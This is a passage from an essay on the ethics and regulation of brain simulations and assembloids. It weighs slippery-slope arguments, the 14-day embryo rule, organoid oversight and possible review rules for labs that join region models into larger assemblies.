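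Each of these ends has its own probability. If the chance of a lifelike running assembly is 59 percent, and someone thinks there is a one in five chance that such software would be a subject, then the chance of a subject is about 12 percent. For someone who accepts Searle's view of programs, it stays at zero however cheap mapping becomes. Better maps make a running cortex more likely, but they are not evidence that it would feel anything. An argument that moves directly from faster microscopes to artificial suffering skips this second step, which is the most uncertain one.

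Twelve percent might still be too high a risk. Volokh says the decision depends on how good the first step is, how bad the feared outcome is, and how much more likely the first step makes that outcome. Even a small chance that a linked model would suffer for months on a supercomputer could justify giving up some research. But it would be a poor reason to stop mapping, because a map has many other uses and officials could still forbid anyone to run it.

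### What "only one region" would commit officials to

The precedent form relies on consistency. Walton quotes the logician Alfred Sidgwick, who in 1910 described the fear that one step would leave people "logically bound" to take another that is plainly wrong. For brain models the argument goes:

1. Officials permitted a visual cortex model because it covered only one region.
2. Every other region is also only one region.
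3. Officials should treat like cases alike.
4. Therefore they should permit a model of every region.
5. Therefore they should permit a model of all the regions joined together.

The fourth line follows from the first three, and a supporter of the region-by-region rule would happily accept it, but the fifth does not follow. A library may let any reader borrow any one book because plenty will be left for others. That reason doesn't apply to one reader taking every book, so the library hasn't agreed to that. Similarly, "it is only one region" is no reason to permit four regions joined together.

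Under a pure region-by-region rule, though, the fifth laboratory doesn't need a precedent, because it never asks for permission. Volokh defines a slippery slope as involving a later decision that other people might get wrong, but here officials have no later decision to make. In that respect the rule is worse than a slippery slope, because even alert officials get no chance to act.

Suppose a country closes part of the gap by also forbidding models of whole brains. Precedent can still widen the meaning of "region". A permit for the visual cortex might reasonably include the part of the thalamus that supplies it. Officials who allowed that pair would find it hard to refuse the motor cortex with its own part of the thalamus. Somebody would then point out that the two models could usefully share one thalamus, since each already includes part of it. An applicant could also describe the whole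 cortex as one structure, even though the Fugaku simulation has 86 regions.

Volokh describes judges extending precedents similarly. Most observers will accept a ruling if the new case is close enough to an earlier one, and a long series of such rulings can end far from where it began. How far officials would go depends on the reason they gave for the first permit. If the reason was that the model was "only one region", it would cover anything an applicant can persuade them to call a region. A finding that a particular model has no feedback between its visual areas would apply to far fewer cases.

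People who raise the precedent argument often leave out the steps between the first approval and the outcome they fear. In 2015 Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, to prevent serious inherited disease, and critics called it the first step toward designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure doesn't automatically mean approving others. Walton considers this exchange a stalemate, because the critics had not explained how one approval would lead to the next. The four-laboratory example at least includes its steps, so anyone who doubts it can say which one would fail.

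### One more link, one more cubic millimetre

Taking one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but if you keep going, only one grain is left. Philosophers call this ancient Greek puzzle a sorites, after the Greek word for heap. To apply it to brain models, let N(k) mean that an assembly with k links is not a subject.

1. N(0): with no links, there is no subject.
2. For every k, if N(k) is true, then N(k + 1) is true, because one link seems too small to matter.
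3. Therefore N(k) is true however many links there are.

Taken literally, this argument is reassuring, because its conclusion is that no amount of linking could create a subject. But the same reasoning also works backwards. If a fully linked assembly is a subject and removing one link never matters, then the four unlinked models already contain a subject. So if the unlinked models contain no subject and the fully linked assembly is one, premise 2 can't be true at every step. The dispute over whether it fails at one exact link or across a blurred range is the same as the one about the dial.

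Walton notes that the puzzle of the heap differs from an ordinary slippery slope because it contains no series of actions leading to danger. It becomes a slippery slope when an official has to approve the links between models. She may be certain that some link, or some range of links, matters and still have no reason to refuse the one she is reviewing. She might also see nothing happen after approving a link that did matter.

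The slippery-slope argument is less convincing for tissue than for links. A cubic millimetre is about one percent of a mouse's cortex, which is not a negligible amount, and officials could fairly easily require a review after every ten cubic millimetres.

A common reply to sorites arguments is that a line can be useful even where no sharp boundary exists. Nobody can explain why a town should limit cars to 50 kilometres an hour rather than 48 or 52, but most towns are safer with a limit near 50 than with none. An official could similarly draw the line at some number of neurons or links and enforce it, while admitting that a slightly different number would have worked as well.

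This is a good defence of arbitrary lines, but it doesn't work for a line drawn by region. Two cars travelling at 50 kilometres an hour never combine into one travelling at 100, but ten models that each cover a tenth of a brain can combine into a model of the whole brain without any of them exceeding its limit. A region-by-region rule has no stopping point because it limits each permit, while any danger depends on the total and on how the parts are connected.

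### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Both sides can find support in the history of embryo research. British law forbids researchers to grow a human embryo in a laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that sets the head-to-tail direction. At about this stage an embryo loses the ability to split into identical twins, so some people regard the stage as the beginning of an individual.

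Bristows' *Human embryo research* recounts that a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the 14-day limit in 1984, six years after the birth of the first IVF baby. Parliament made it law in 1990, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* notes that many other jurisdictions have adopted it. Warnock admitted that the number was partly arbitrary but explained, in a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, that "everyone can count up to 14". With a fixed number of days, inspectors could check laboratory records without first settling when a human life begins to matter.

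The limit has lasted 36 years in British law. For most of that time it was easy to obey, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for close to 14 days. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. So the limit has faced serious pressure for only about ten years.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence universities and journals worldwide, took embryo research beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion and said that, where a country's law allowed such research and the public broadly supported it, reviewers could consider in a special review whether a project justified the extra time. The guidelines could not change national laws, so the British limit stayed in force.

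Britain's regulator of embryo research, the HFEA, has since recommended that Parliament extend the limit, because researchers can increasingly sustain embryos for longer. The proposed limit is 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In late 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* still presented the choice as open.

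Dutch legislators relaxed one limit on embryo research and kept another. In November 2026 their Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Until then, scientists could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. The new law keeps the 14-day limit, although the Health Council of the Netherlands had earlier advised extending it to 28 days. Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d'embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026) reports that one senator who opposed the law warned of a knock-on effect. The law also forbids implanting the new embryos in a womb, and a central committee must review every project.

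People who believe in the slippery slope can point out that pressure to move the limit grew as soon as researchers came close to it. Research within the limit also taught them how to keep embryos alive longer, which fits Volokh's account of how experience with one step can make the next easier. An older BioEdge article quotes an assurance that 28 days would be "an inflexible barrier", but people who have watched the campaign to move the first limit may not find that convincing.

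Sceptics can reply that the British limit has not changed and that the country has not started growing babies in laboratories. If Parliament extends the limit, it will have done so after years of open debate. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun calls the rule a tool of public policy, not a strict moral distinction. If he is right, revising it need not be a moral failure. People who think a 20-day embryo has the same moral status as a child will disagree. Under Volokh's definition, whether a change counts as a slippery slope depends partly on whether you oppose the result.

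The history of the 14-day limit on embryo research supports drawing a line that anyone can check, though even that limit came under pressure once it began to restrict real experiments. A region-by-region rule would face such pressure from the start, because laboratories already link region models. It would also lack the 14-day limit's main strength, which is that researchers can't get around it by combining two seven-day embryos.

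Embryo models are a closer parallel because researchers assemble them from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. In 2023, one team made models that resembled embryos about 14 days old. Britain's 1990 law does not expressly cover such models, so the 14-day rule has worked better for embryos that grow than for embryo-like structures built from parts.

### The slope toward overregulation

Region-by-region rules could also lead officials to forbid more and more. Suppose they forbid a detailed model of the visual cortex because, on Lamme's theory, its internal feedback might make it conscious. If their reason is that nobody can rule this out, it applies equally to every network with feedback, including many that have nothing to do with brains. Setting up a licensing office also gives officials staff, experience and legal powers, so each further restriction takes less work. And removing one link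 from a forbidden assembly never makes it clearly safe, so they may see no point at which to stop forbidding.

A limit can discourage work that it doesn't forbid. The Progress Educational Trust argues that the 14-day rule puts researchers off projects that only approach 14 days, because permission and funding are harder to get. The charity campaigns for a longer limit, so its claim needs independent support, but the effect is plausible. A vaguer rule about possible experience in brain models would probably discourage even more work, since researchers could not tell how close they were to the limit. But overregulation is no more inevitable than artificial suffering. The British rule has not grown into a ban on all embryo research, and the regulator now wants to loosen it.

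If the rules did come to restrict single-region models because someone might later join them, patients could be worse off. Coupled models of seizures and of deep brain stimulation may eventually help doctors decide where to operate or place an electrode. The restrictions would delay that work, even if nobody ever built a worrying assembly.

Strict rules on brain models could also harm animals. If scientists can't study a simulated mouse cortex, they will study some of their questions in living mice, and there is far less doubt that living mice can suffer. In 2022 the US Congress ended the requirement that companies test new drugs on animals and named computer models among the alternatives. Strict rules would work against that change. But the hope that region models will spare animals is still mostly untested. Nobody seems to have estimated how many animals they replace, and building them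 uses animals too, including the 73 mice recorded for OmniMouse.

In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, Hugh LaFollette complains that people mainly use slippery slope arguments to defend the status quo by making others afraid of change. The status quo appears to be that no country regulates brain models by region, so his complaint applies to warnings about overregulation at least as much as to warnings about assemblies.

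David Enoch goes further in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments, You're on a Very Slippery Slope* (2001). Slippery slope arguments depend on people being imperfect at keeping to distinctions. But people are also imperfect at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so by the same reasoning they should stop using them altogether. This is a problem for anyone who wants strict control of region models. If officials can't be trusted to keep to the distinction between single regions and assemblies, it is unclear why they should be trusted to keep to one between dangerous and harmless assemblies.

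Fear of both slopes can block rules that most people would accept. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. An ethicist might oppose a visual cortex model that she considers harmless because she expects someone to build a whole cortex next. A neuroscientist might oppose a review of whole-cortex assemblies that he considers reasonable because he expects it to spread to his model of epilepsy. Volokh suggests making the feared outcome harder to reach. For example, some gun owners might accept registration if the constitution firmly protected them from confiscation. The ethicist would have less reason to oppose single regions if joining them required a separate decision. The neuroscientist would have less reason to oppose that requirement if the law protected models that stayed unconnected.

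## Rules that look at the assembly and not only at its parts

A separate decision about joining models would be new for brain software, but biologists already join brain regions in living tissue and have begun to argue about who should review it. They fuse organoids that resemble different regions into assembloids, in which neurons from one organoid grow into the next and form synapses there. In one respect, assembloids call for more caution than software. Integrated information theory and biological naturalism both imply that a brain simulated on an ordinary computer feels nothing, but neither rules out feeling in living neurons.

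### Four organoids in a row and four in a ring

Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University has built a version of the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain, described in *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* (Kim, Imaizumi et al., 2025). *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain* (Goldman, 2025) explains how the team made it. They turned volunteers' skin cells into stem cells and grew four kinds of organoid, one each to resemble the sensory neurons beside the spinal cord, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the area of cortex that handles touch. Each organoid was about 2.5 millimetres across and held close to a million cells. The team laid the four side by side, and about 100 days later they had fused into a strand a centimetre long.

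When the researchers put capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, on the sensory organoid, waves of activity ran through all four parts. According to the review *Decoding Pain*, they also stimulated the tissue with light, glutamate and relatives of ATP, a chemical that damaged cells release. They recorded the responses with calcium imaging and electrodes.

Some people inherit a fault in Nav1.7, a channel found mainly in pain-sensing neurons, and feel either far too much pain or none. The version that causes excessive pain made the waves more frequent. When the channel was disabled, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a painful chemical, but the synchronised wave through the other organoids disappeared. Someone who examined only the sensory organoid could easily have missed the change. This is good evidence from living tissue for premise 2 of the argument from assembly,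 that coupling can produce new properties.

Pașca says the assembloid feels no pain, because other parts of the brain have to process the signals before anyone feels anything unpleasant. The bioethicist Alta Charo makes a similar point in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026). Kirsty Bannister, who studies pain, told The Scientist that the assembloid lacks the descending pathway through which the brain acts on the spinal cord. All three give sensible reasons not to worry about this assembloid, but the reasons depend on parts it lacks, so somebody would have to check them again whenever a laboratory added one.

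Pașca's team also spent four years learning to build assembloids with four parts, including one in which the organoids form a ring. Stanford's *Multi-Regional Human Neural Circuits in Assembloids Derived from Pluripotent Stem Cells* describes the ring as running from cortex to striatum (a deep structure that helps select movements), midbrain, thalamus and back to cortex. At first the organoids either merged completely or drifted apart. According to The Transmitter's *Assembloids illuminate circuit-level changes linked to autism, neurodevelopment*, the team solved this with 3D-printed wells that held the four organoids in place until they connected.

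After another 100 days or so, activity in the four parts began to synchronise. In *Assembloid model to study loop circuits of the human nervous system*, Miura, Kim and colleagues traced the connections with a rabies virus, which spreads from a neuron to the neurons that send it signals. They found links across the whole network. When they removed one copy of ASH1L, a gene involved in autism and Tourette syndrome, synchronised activity increased throughout the circuit. Pașca told The Transmitter that an assembloid has to have "something more than the sum of the parts" to count as one.

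The difference between a row and a ring matters under IIT 4.0, because a chain in which signals travel only one way can't be a single subject. But the pain pathway may not be purely one-way. Its last two parts are the thalamus and the cortex, and *Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders* notes that connections grow in both directions when researchers fuse thalamic and cortical organoids. Izhiman, Anamala and colleagues (2026), in *Recreating the human brain*, review assembloids from other laboratories, one that joins a retina, a thalamus and a cortex, and another in which cortical tissue drives a spinal cord that makes muscle contract. They point out that present assembloids resemble only early stages of development, and that those joining thalamus to cortex have a simplified thalamus and no sensory input.

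### What stem-cell guidelines require

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) issued guidelines in 2021 and updated them in 2025. In a passage quoted in The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?*, the society finds no evidence that any brain organoid is conscious or feels pain, but asks researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as they keep organoids for longer or assemble several of them. Even so, the guidelines require researchers only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the tissue is.

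That requirement comes from the Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), which summarises a three-day meeting that Pașca hosted in California in November 2025 with scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists. In the United States, research committees review proposals from their own institution one at a time. An animal welfare committee must review work that transplants an organoid into a rat, but fusing the same organoid with three others may require only a report.

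Participants doubted that these committees could see what many laboratories were achieving together. One working group said, "There is no central repository," so nobody knows how much of this research is going on. The four laboratories with region permits would create the same problem, because no office would have a file on the assembly, though each would have a complete file on one model.

The conference participants also proposed a partial solution. They wanted somebody to define "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would move a project from simple reporting to compulsory ethical review. They suggested comparing organoids with animals that probably have experiences, and watching for sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own state. They set no numerical thresholds, because they wanted academics to keep working on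 those while others drafted practical guidance.

They judged current organoids unlikely to be sentient, partly because organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers consider essential for consciousness in mammals. That reason is already weaker for assembloids, since some contain a simple version of those connections. The other reasons still hold for most assembloids, which have no senses, can't act on the world and have no body to regulate. But the largest organoids contain one to two million neurons, more than a honeybee has, and many scientists take seriously the possibility that bees feel. Presenters also stressed that although most assembloids join two to four kinds of organoid, nothing prevents researchers from adding more.

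Anyone can check the participants' reasons against the anatomy, which helps if someone distrusts a reassuring verdict from a meeting whose host makes assembloids. The participants also called for more monitoring than exists now, and disagreed mainly about how strict it should be. In interviews with The Transmitter, the sociologist John Evans preferred guidelines enforced only by colleagues' disapproval, while the neuroscientist Guo-li Ming wanted limits on research that aims to create organoids with something like consciousness or pain. Kate MacDuffie, who studies research ethics, would give the existing stem-cell committees more money and shared criteria, because each now works alone.

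Most working groups favoured guidance over binding rules, with journals and funders encouraging people to follow it. That would have little effect on a company that neither publishes nor applies for grants. In August 2026, 28bio (2026) began to offer drug developers tests on pairs of cortical organoids, which it connects on a plate of electrodes and trains with electrical stimulation. One of the tests uses a virtual maze. The company's own claims need independent confirmation, but they show that joined tissue has become a commercial service. Both organoids in each pair resemble the cortex, so under a rule based on the number of brain regions, the pair would count as only one.

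### Why software needs different rules

Copying a program and its exact state takes minutes, while an assembloid takes months to grow and nobody can duplicate a finished one. If one copy of an assembly were a subject, a thousand copies would be a thousand subjects, and at normal speed they would together have almost three years of experience in a day. A permit for software therefore has to limit the number of copies and how long they may run, which a permit for tissue rarely needs to do.

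Tissue also runs at biological speed, whereas software runs as fast as the hardware allows. The Fugaku cortex runs far slower than a living brain, but a small assembly could run ten times faster than one and simulate a year in about five weeks. An annual inspection that suits an incubator might therefore be far too rare for a computer.

Most of the cost of software is in building the first version. A laboratory that wants a second assembloid must pay again for cells, nutrients and months of care, and an inspector can trace those purchases. Running a second copy of a program costs only the computing time, and from outside, the server running it looks like any other busy server.

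Once inspectors have found the software, though, they can learn far more about it than about an assembloid. Every link is in the code, with its direction and strength, and a laboratory can cut one and rerun the experiment from the same starting point. Pașca told Goldman that his team doesn't need to know how an assembloid's circuits assemble, because the cells find one another. In-Hyun Park, who has built assembloids at Yale, called the connections "a little bit random". A law that named particular links could work for software, but a biologist growing assembloids might break it by accident.

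Requiring approval before the first run is less of a burden on software than it would be on living tissue. A laboratory can save a software assembly, stop it for a month and resume from the same state, whereas tissue keeps developing while officials decide.

### Two laws against judging only the parts

European law requires developers to assess the environmental effects of certain large projects before they can go ahead. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled against Spain for not requiring an assessment of a section of railway about 13 kilometres long that was part of a long-distance line. If this had been lawful, developers could have avoided assessment of a large project, such as a long railway, by dividing it into small ones.

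An earlier case, against Ireland in 1999, is closer to the situation of the four laboratories. Ireland had exempted peat extraction, forestry and other projects below certain sizes. The court objected that many exempt projects could together do serious damage, and that Ireland had set its thresholds without considering this cumulative effect. The objection applied even if the projects belonged to different developers and none of them was trying to cheat. Similarly, an assembly can cause concern even though all four laboratories acted in good faith.

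These laws still need a way to decide which projects belong together. In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled on a proposed 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. It held that the federal agency reviewing the railway did not have to study the effects of oil wells and refineries at either end, because they were separate projects. A lawyer for any of the four laboratories could argue that the fifth's work is a separate project too. A law on assemblies should therefore put the duty on whoever joins the models, so that nobody has to prove that the builders planned the assembly together.

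The second precedent is a 2009 US executive order on government secrets, which allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't, and if that association or relationship meets the usual standard for classification. The order thus protects the connections (C in the argument from assembly) while leaving the parts unclassified.

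But it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A separate law on nuclear secrets applies to private citizens, and in 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had worked out much of it from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months, until the government dropped the case because similar material had appeared elsewhere. Regulators who tried to keep a wiring diagram for four published brain models secret would probably fail in the same way. But they have less need for secrecy than the officials of 1979 did, because publishing a wiring diagram hurts nobody. An assembly can suffer only if someone runs it, so the law can regulate running it without restricting publication of the diagram.

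### Six rules for the fifth laboratory

An office that issues region permits could try to approve combinations in advance, but there are too many. With n permitted models, the number of ways to choose two or more of them is

2ⁿ − n − 1

Four models can be combined into 11 different groups of two or more, and ten models into 1,013, before anyone decides on the wiring. Four models alone have 12 possible one-way links between them, and including or omitting each link gives 4,096 wiring diagrams. Officials can therefore review only the assemblies that people intend to run. Six designs for conducting or avoiding such reviews have different effects on the fifth laboratory.

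| Rule | Who notifies whom | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits by region only | The four builders apply to a permit office; the fifth laboratory tells nobody | A region model that is worrying by itself | Every assembly | Four applications |
| Review of two-way coupling | The fifth laboratory notifies the office before it adds the first return link | The assembly at an early stage | A subject within one region; regions that researchers train together | Many notices about harmless models |
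| Limits on particular links | The fifth laboratory applies to the office for each link on a list | Links that a chosen theory considers decisive | Links that matter on other theories; detours | Low for most work, high for anyone who studies a listed circuit |
| Size trigger | Whoever runs the system notifies the office before it passes a set number of neurons | Very large assemblies | Small systems with the right organisation | Low for small laboratories |
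| Trigger based on activity | Whoever runs the system reports a listed pattern to the office | Systems that start to act like a waking brain | Experience without a listed pattern; whatever happens before the report | Monitoring of every run |
| Cap on the whole | Nobody below the cap has to notify anyone; nobody may exceed it | The most complete brain models | Everything below the cap | Loss of some whole-brain research |

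Region permits are worth keeping only if a single region can be a subject of experience, as Lamme's theory allows. If it can, an office that dropped them would miss a visual cortex model that needed review before anyone linked it to other models.

A rule about two-way coupling needs a test, because a link drawn on a diagram may transmit almost no signal. The laboratory can run the assembly twice from the same saved state, with the same random numbers, and slightly change one model's activity in the second run. If the other model's later activity differs between the runs, the changed model affects it. The laboratory then repeats the test in the other direction. This would reveal a link that does almost nothing, such as the visual one in Eon's virtual fly.

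The test also limits paperwork, because a laboratory would need only one notice for each assembly and a new one when it adds a region or greatly strengthens the links. Hater's mouse brain model has 98 regions, so a notice for every pair would mean 4,753 notices. Most notices would concern coarse models that no theory gives much reason to worry about, and officials could clear them in a day. If officials took three months over each, researchers would have good reason to resent the rule.

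A laboratory can also easily get around the rule by training the regions jointly and claiming that it hasn't coupled anything. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover any running model that includes more than one region, however its builders made it. Reviewers would have to examine what the network can do and how information moves within it.

Limits on particular links would leave most assemblies alone. A regulator might restrict two-way links between visual and prefrontal models because of workspace theory, or between the thalamus and layer 5 of the cortex because of dendritic integration theory. But doctors want to understand the same links. The Transmitter reports that too little synchrony between thalamus and cortex is associated with autism and schizophrenia, and too much with absence seizures, in which a person briefly stops responding. Such limits would most hinder research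 on those conditions. They would also be easy to avoid, since a laboratory that may not link the visual and prefrontal models directly can send the signals through the thalamus model.

Size is much easier to check if officials count the whole assembly, but neuron count can be a poor guide to what needs review. Sandberg has worried about CyberChild, a simulated infant created by the scientist Rodney Cotterill. It had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but its many regions were connected roughly as in a mammal, and it had a simulated body that needed milk. A rule based on size would require a review of a million randomly wired neurons but not of CyberChild.

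Triggers based on activity are meant to catch cases that triggers based on size miss. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* (Lavazza, 2020) describes how, in 2019, Elan Ohayon and two colleagues used computer models of networks to look for patterns that might indicate sentience. They concluded that organoid research was dangerously close to creating sentience and might already have done so. They also admitted that their method would miss other forms of sentience. If those patterns were enough for sentience by themselves, the simulations that Ohayon's team used as a guide might need protection too.

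False alarms would be common. Lavazza also describes organoids whose electrical rhythms resembled those of premature babies so closely that software trained on the babies could estimate the organoids' age. That resemblance didn't make the organoids equivalent to babies. According to UCLA Health's *Stem cell-derived brain models offer a new window into how anesthesia works*, assembloids can reproduce the main electrical changes that occur in people under a general anaesthetic. This makes them useful for studying the drugs, but it doesn't show that the assembloids were aware before receiving them.

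With software, developers can also train a pattern away. If a licence depended on a model not igniting, a laboratory might adjust the model until the official measure stayed low, without changing whatever the measure was supposed to detect. The trigger also works only after the pattern has appeared, which is too late for that run. Officials could reduce this risk by limiting the first runs to a few simulated seconds.

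A cap on the size of the combined model is the simplest protection against somebody assembling a complete brain, and, like the 14-day rule, an inspector could enforce it without a theory of consciousness. Its effect depends on the measure used. A cap on the number of regions would forbid Hater's epilepsy model, which covers the entire mouse brain but includes only a hundred detailed neurons. A cap on detailed neurons would permit that model but could forbid the Fugaku cortex. An official could combine the two measures, but would still have to justify where the limit was set.

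For the fifth laboratory, the best arrangement is probably to require a short notice for every two-way assembly, and a full review only if the assembly is also large, highly detailed or intended to run for a long time. A few exceptions could extend the rules to systems like CyberChild, which have many regions and simulated needs. Most epilepsy research could then continue after a day's delay. The notices would also give somebody a list of existing assemblies, which the Asilomar participants found was missing for organoids.

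McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, opposes rules that would stop organoid research if consciousness appeared. He expects sufficiently complex assembloids to become conscious eventually, and he accepts this for the sake of treatments for human brain disorders. He argues that single organoids are too simple to model many diseases, and that a useful model of a condition such as post-traumatic stress may have to be able to experience stress. He admits that his view puts human welfare first and that critics can reasonably call this speciesism.

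McKeown's argument is a serious objection to a strict cap, because a cap may forbid the most useful models. It is a weaker objection to notice and review, which don't automatically stop anything. Even someone who accepts his trade-off needs to know how likely suffering is and what patients could gain, and a review is one way to find out. The trade-off also differs for software, because researchers who study how a seizure spreads can often leave out the parts that might make the seizure unpleasant, or run one copy even if a thousand would be more convenient.

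### Models that anyone can download

Every rule in the table assumes that officials can find the fifth laboratory. If the region models are public, it might be a company abroad or a student with a good computer. The four builders can't notify anyone about an assembly they have never heard of, so a duty to notify that applied only to builders would fail.

Regulators could ask builders to publish their equations and results openly but release the full trained model only to people who identify themselves and agree to report any coupling. Medical researchers already share sensitive genetic data in roughly this way. The restriction works best if it is in place before the model's first open release. Keeping models entirely private would hurt science badly, because other researchers need the code to find errors and test claims, as the dispute over Eon's fly showed.

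Licences are a lighter option. A laboratory that releases a visual cortex model could let everyone use it on condition that they register any two-way assembly containing it. Honest users would mostly comply, and a dishonest one would at least have broken a contract. But the laboratory would have to discover the breach and pay for a lawsuit, and few neuroscientists have the time or money for that.

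Access to supercomputers is a better checkpoint. The fifth laboratory would need one to run something like the Fugaku cortex, and the few organisations that own suitable machines already decide who may use them. A supercomputer centre could ask each applicant whether the project couples brain models in both directions, and pass the answer to the office. Journals and funders could ask the same question. These checks would catch large assemblies whose creators want recognition for them, which is probably most large assemblies for now.

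Small or private assemblies would escape these rules. Finding them all would require a regulator to inspect ordinary computers, an enormous intrusion for a risk that nobody can yet measure. It seems more reasonable to accept that some tiny assemblies will go unreported, and to lower the reporting threshold if evidence appears that they matter.

### Assuming the most, or taking proportionate care

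A reviewer who receives an assembly still has to decide how to treat it. Under Sandberg's principle of "assuming the most" for brain emulations, people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Someone who emulates a mouse should therefore treat the emulation with the care they owe a real mouse. Sandberg suggests this could include virtual painkillers, which should work better than real ones because a programmer can block exactly the right signals.

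For a single region, what the principle requires depends on what counts as the original. The original could be a piece of visual cortex cut off from everything else, like an isolated hemisphere, or the working visual cortex of a healthy mouse. The principle requires very little if the original is the disconnected piece. If the original is the cortex in the healthy mouse, it is unclear which mental properties belong to the cortex and which belong to the mouse.

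The assembly's original is even odder, because no mouse consists of only a visual cortex, a motor cortex, a thalamus and a prefrontal cortex, and the four models may come from four animals. The nearest living comparison is a whole mouse, so a reviewer who assumed the most would apply the ordinary rules for animal experiments. That would probably give the assembly more protection than it needs, but committees for animal research already exist, and their members know how to ask whether an experiment needs to cause distress. The principle is much less helpful for digital twins, which aren't emulations in Zanichelli's sense.

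In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch starts with the evidence for feeling and pays less attention to the original. He first asks whether, on a view that informed people take seriously, there is a realistic possibility that a system is sentient. If so, and if there is enough evidence to identify what could harm it, the system is a "sentience candidate", and people have a duty to consider precautions. These should be proportionate to the risk. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate, because the question involves values as well as science. He also wants rules on artificial sentience to anticipate where current technology could credibly lead.

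Under this approach, a visual cortex model would usually need little protection. Even if Lamme is right and it has visual experiences, nothing suggests that a visual cortex alone can have the good or bad feelings that Birch calls sentience. The four-region assembly is a stronger candidate because under workspace theory it has a realistic chance of being conscious, but it lacks most of the structures that scientists connect with pain, fear and pleasure. It would also pass Birch's brainstem rule if someone extended that rule from organoids to software, since none of the four models covers a brainstem.

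The verdict could change if the laboratory added a fifth model of a brainstem that controls arousal. On some views that Birch considers realistic, the brainstem would matter more than the other four regions combined. Biologists already face a similar choice, because the ring-shaped assembloid includes midbrain tissue. Nobody seems to have reported sleep-wake cycles in it, so it doesn't appear to meet Birch's rule, but a later assembloid might.

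A reviewer would set different conditions under the two approaches. Suppose the fifth laboratory wants to run its assembly for six months with a simulated body that can be injured. If she assumed the most, she would require the protections a real mouse would get from the first day. If she followed Birch, she would ask what could realistically feel bad in this system. She might then allow the six months, forbid the simulated injuries unless the study needed them, and require a new review before anyone added a brainstem. The second approach restricts research less but relies more on her judging the evidence well. The first is safer if she has no expert to advise her and the assembly is a faithful copy of most of a mouse's brain.
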